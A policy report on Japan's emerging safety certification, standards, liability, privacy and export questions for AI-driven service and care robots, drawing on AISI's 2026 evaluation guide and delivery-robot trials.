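Makers and importers of products that consumers use at home must report serious accidents to the government within ten days. This duty may not cover a robot sold only to care homes. Delivery robots on pavements have had their own rules since 2023. The robots must pass an inspection, the operator must notify the prefecture's public safety commission, and a person must be able to take control remotely at any time.

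Standards contain far more technical detail. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but customers and insurers often ask for them.

| Standard | What it covers | Status | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation, including work beside people | Revised in 2025 | Care homes, shops and other public places |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, including wearable aids | First published in 2014; a broader revision was under way in 2025 | How to test a model that developers keep retraining |
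| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance actively | In early drafting in 2025; probably unfinished in late 2026 | Use outside industry |
| ISO 31101 | How companies run robot services safely | Published in 2023, based on a Japanese standard | The design of the robot itself |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in systems that perform safety functions | Published in 2024 as guidance | Requirements a product can pass or fail |

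Japan's AI law, which came fully into force in September 2025, is mainly meant to promote AI. The government can investigate harmful uses and give advice, and businesses are expected to cooperate, but the law has no fines and no technical requirements for robots. The more detailed AI guidelines for businesses are voluntary. The government plans to update them in March 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). The draft covers robots as well as software agents, and sets out separate duties for developers, providers and users in giving AI only the permissions it needs and stopping it when something goes wrong.

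### What the strategy promises and what exists

Japan's Cabinet Secretariat promises a certification scheme backed by advanced testing and a review of safety regulation. Progress by late 2026 was uneven.

| Promise | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety certificate | Under consideration in the July roadmap, with no opening date |
| Certificate as a condition for subsidies | Planned, but with no new certificate to require |
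| Security label | A label for connected devices exists; the ministries may use or extend it for robots |
| Safety criteria for AI robots | First guide published in July; VLAs left for later |
| Test methods and benchmark data | Due by March 2027 |

The AI Safety Institute (AISI), which Japan's government founded in February 2024 to develop ways of assessing AI, is the Cabinet Office's named partner for working out the certificate. AISI's robotics group includes Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Panasonic, Hitachi and the certification body JQA. These companies know the machines well, but some would be judged by the criteria they are helping to write. AISI should therefore publish the test results and let outsiders challenge the criteria.

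The group's first guide, *AI ロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド* (2026), covers robots that share space with people and use language, image-recognition or speech-recognition models. It leaves vision-language-action models (VLAs) and robot foundation models to later editions, although the strategy depends on them. AISI says the guide guarantees neither safety nor legal compliance. Its criteria are still useful for a meal robot because they include stability, privacy, human intervention and whether the robot recognizes the situation correctly.

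The guide draws on two trials with real robots, which Yoshihiro Nakabo (中坊, 2026) described in *JAI-Trust ロボティクス分野の取り組み*. In one, a robot took an order, collected a drink from a café and delivered it to a meeting room. Assessors found that their criteria were weak on everyday problems. The robot might interrupt the wrong meeting, fail to get someone to open a door, or hit something because its map was out of date. It might also startle someone into falling, which no limit on contact force would prevent.

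In the other trial, two delivery robots encountered traffic cones near a Tokyo station. One drove around them by itself, while the other stopped and alerted a remote operator, who steered it past. The testers noticed no particular difference between the two, which suggests that remote help can be an acceptable substitute for autonomy, at least when an operator is available.

METI's research plan of January 2026 should fill some of the gaps. It includes trials of two products for daily life and two collaborative robots by March 2027, along with benchmark data and work on international standards. NEDO has also supported general guidelines and test procedures for finding risks in AI systems, according to *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026).

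Robots also need to be secure, because an attacker who controls one can use it to hurt people. *Physical AI Brings New Promise but Raises Hacking Risks*, from News On Japan, describes a demonstration in which a hack made a robot dog suddenly fall over. The ministries suggest using or extending JC-STAR, Japan's security label for connected devices. A label like this can confirm basics such as secure passwords and updates, but not that a robot will ignore a malicious instruction on a piece of paper in front of its camera.

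Until the new safety certificate is available, the ministries could accept certificates under the existing ISO standards for simple tasks, so that robots that are safe enough don't miss out on subsidies.

### Who pays for an injury

Suppose a resident cuts a foot on the broken plate. Four parties may have contributed to the accident, and the resident would have a different claim against each.

| Party | What it controls | Possible claim | Main difficulty |
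|---|---|---|---|
| Care home | Staffing, rooms and when the robot runs | Failure to take proper care | The home may have followed every instruction |
| Robot maker | Hardware, safety limits and choice of model | Product liability | The resident has to show a defect |
| Model developer | Learned movements and updates | Negligence | Carelessness is hard to prove from a model's weights |
| System integrator | Maps, settings and training on site | Negligence | Others may have changed the settings later |

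Under Japan's Product Liability Act, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. But the product must have been defective when the maker delivered it, a requirement that is hard to apply to a robot that changes through updates. Software by itself doesn't count as a product, although a fault in built-in software can make the whole robot defective. The maker can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. New European Union rules go further for products sold from 9 December 2026, treating software as a product and allowing makers to be held liable for defective updates.

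An injured care worker is in a better position than the resident, because public accident insurance pays without anyone having to prove fault.

Nakabo points out that only people, not AI, can take responsibility, and that a maker can't control everything a robot with learned behavior does. His group wants companies to settle responsibility in contracts and keep logs of what happened. For the café robot, the group drew up a model linking each risk to the party that should prevent it. Using ChatGPT cut part of this work from half a day to a few minutes, with people checking the result. The logs may be the deciding evidence in a dispute, so the resident's lawyer needs access to them even if only the robot maker can read them.

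The government has not settled the question of liability. A study group has been discussing civil liability for the use of AI, according to the contents of Ishikawa, Hattori and Yamazaki's *Japanese policy and regulatory developments* (2026). In May, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party asked METI in its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) to set up an expert panel on liability, certification, insurance and whether owners should have to register AI robots.

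The insurer Tokio Marine & Nichido planned to start selling a policy for mobile physical AI robots in November 2026, covering repairs and damages owed to others, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026). Insurance helps a small care home take the risk of using a robot and helps ensure that victims are compensated. Premiums may eventually show which robots cause the most accidents, though insurers have little data to start with.

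### Cameras at work and in care

A care-home robot that brings meals to bedrooms also films residents who may be half-dressed, confused or in pain. Under Japan's privacy law, video that identifies a person is personal information. The care home must specify what it will use the video for, and generally needs consent before giving it to another company for that company's own purposes. It can hire a contractor to process the video, but the contractor can't freely use it to train a model for other customers. The data cycle at the centre of the government's strategy therefore depends on permission from the people filmed.

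Residents with dementia may be unable to consent to a robot's recordings of them being used for training, and visitors may not know that the robot is recording. Workers can find it hard to refuse their employer, especially if the video also shows how fast they work. Employers should ask for this consent separately from consent to use the robot, and promise not to use the recordings to judge staff.

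Developers can often blur faces without losing much useful data, because a model learning to carry plates relies mainly on images of hands and objects. When a robot lifts a resident, however, the face may show the first sign of pain. Privacy will be harder still to protect when robots help with bathing and using the toilet, and makers may have to rely more on touch and depth sensors than on ordinary cameras. In the café trial, assessors also checked that the robot revealed as little personal information as possible when it spoke in public.

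In May 2026, parliament was considering a reform of the privacy law, which the ruling party wanted to use to make private data more available for AI. Easier access would help developers, but families could lose all trust in robots if they were surprised to learn that care homes were making recordings.

### Does strict safety help Japan sell abroad?

The government hopes that Japan's reputation for safe, reliable machines will help it compete with cheaper Chinese robots. Earlier products give this hope only limited support. In 2014 Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed that partly turns into a wheelchair, became the first product certified under ISO 13482. Cyberdyne's HAL, a powered suit that helps patients move their legs, won medical approval in Europe in 2013, in Japan in 2015 and in the United States in 2017. HAL needed these approvals to be sold as a medical device. Even so, neither product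 became a large export business, and Cyberdyne's sales have remained at a few billion yen a year.

Collaborative robots are a better example of rules slowing Japan down. The Danish company Universal Robots sold its first in 2008, when Japanese employers still generally had to fence off any robot with a motor above 80 watts. Japan's Kawada designed its two-armed Nextage around motors below that limit. Fanuc released its first collaborative robot only in 2015, after the government had clarified the rule, and by then Universal Robots was well established. Other factors contributed to the delay, including Fanuc's success with ordinary robots. But motor power was a poor measure of danger, since a weak arm holding a knife can do more harm than a strong one moving slowly.

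Foreign rules may make good safety evidence more valuable. From January 2027, the EU's new machinery regulation is due to require an outside assessment when self-learning software performs a safety function. A Japanese robot with a separate conventional safety system might avoid much of that assessment. South Korea began drafting safety guidelines for humanoids in October 2026, before a planned purchase of about 1,700 robots in 2027, according to ETNews (2026). If Japan takes much longer to write its own criteria, its robot makers may have to design for foreign ones.

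Robots certified as safe can still be barred from a market. The United States is banning imports of new foreign-made humanoids on national security grounds, according to Japan Today's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*. The ban targets China, but Japanese companies would also have to build new humanoid models in the United States to sell them there, unless Japan gets an exemption.

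The workshop experts warned that a robot designed to be perfectly safe can be one that nobody wants. They suggested finding out what can be made safe, then introducing robots first where people don't touch them, next among trained staff and finally among the public. Japan's pavement robots show that this can work, because the government wrote rules for one kind of machine instead of waiting for general rules. A certificate for slow, wheeled robots that carry goods could come next, while humanoids in private homes would have to wait for better evidence.
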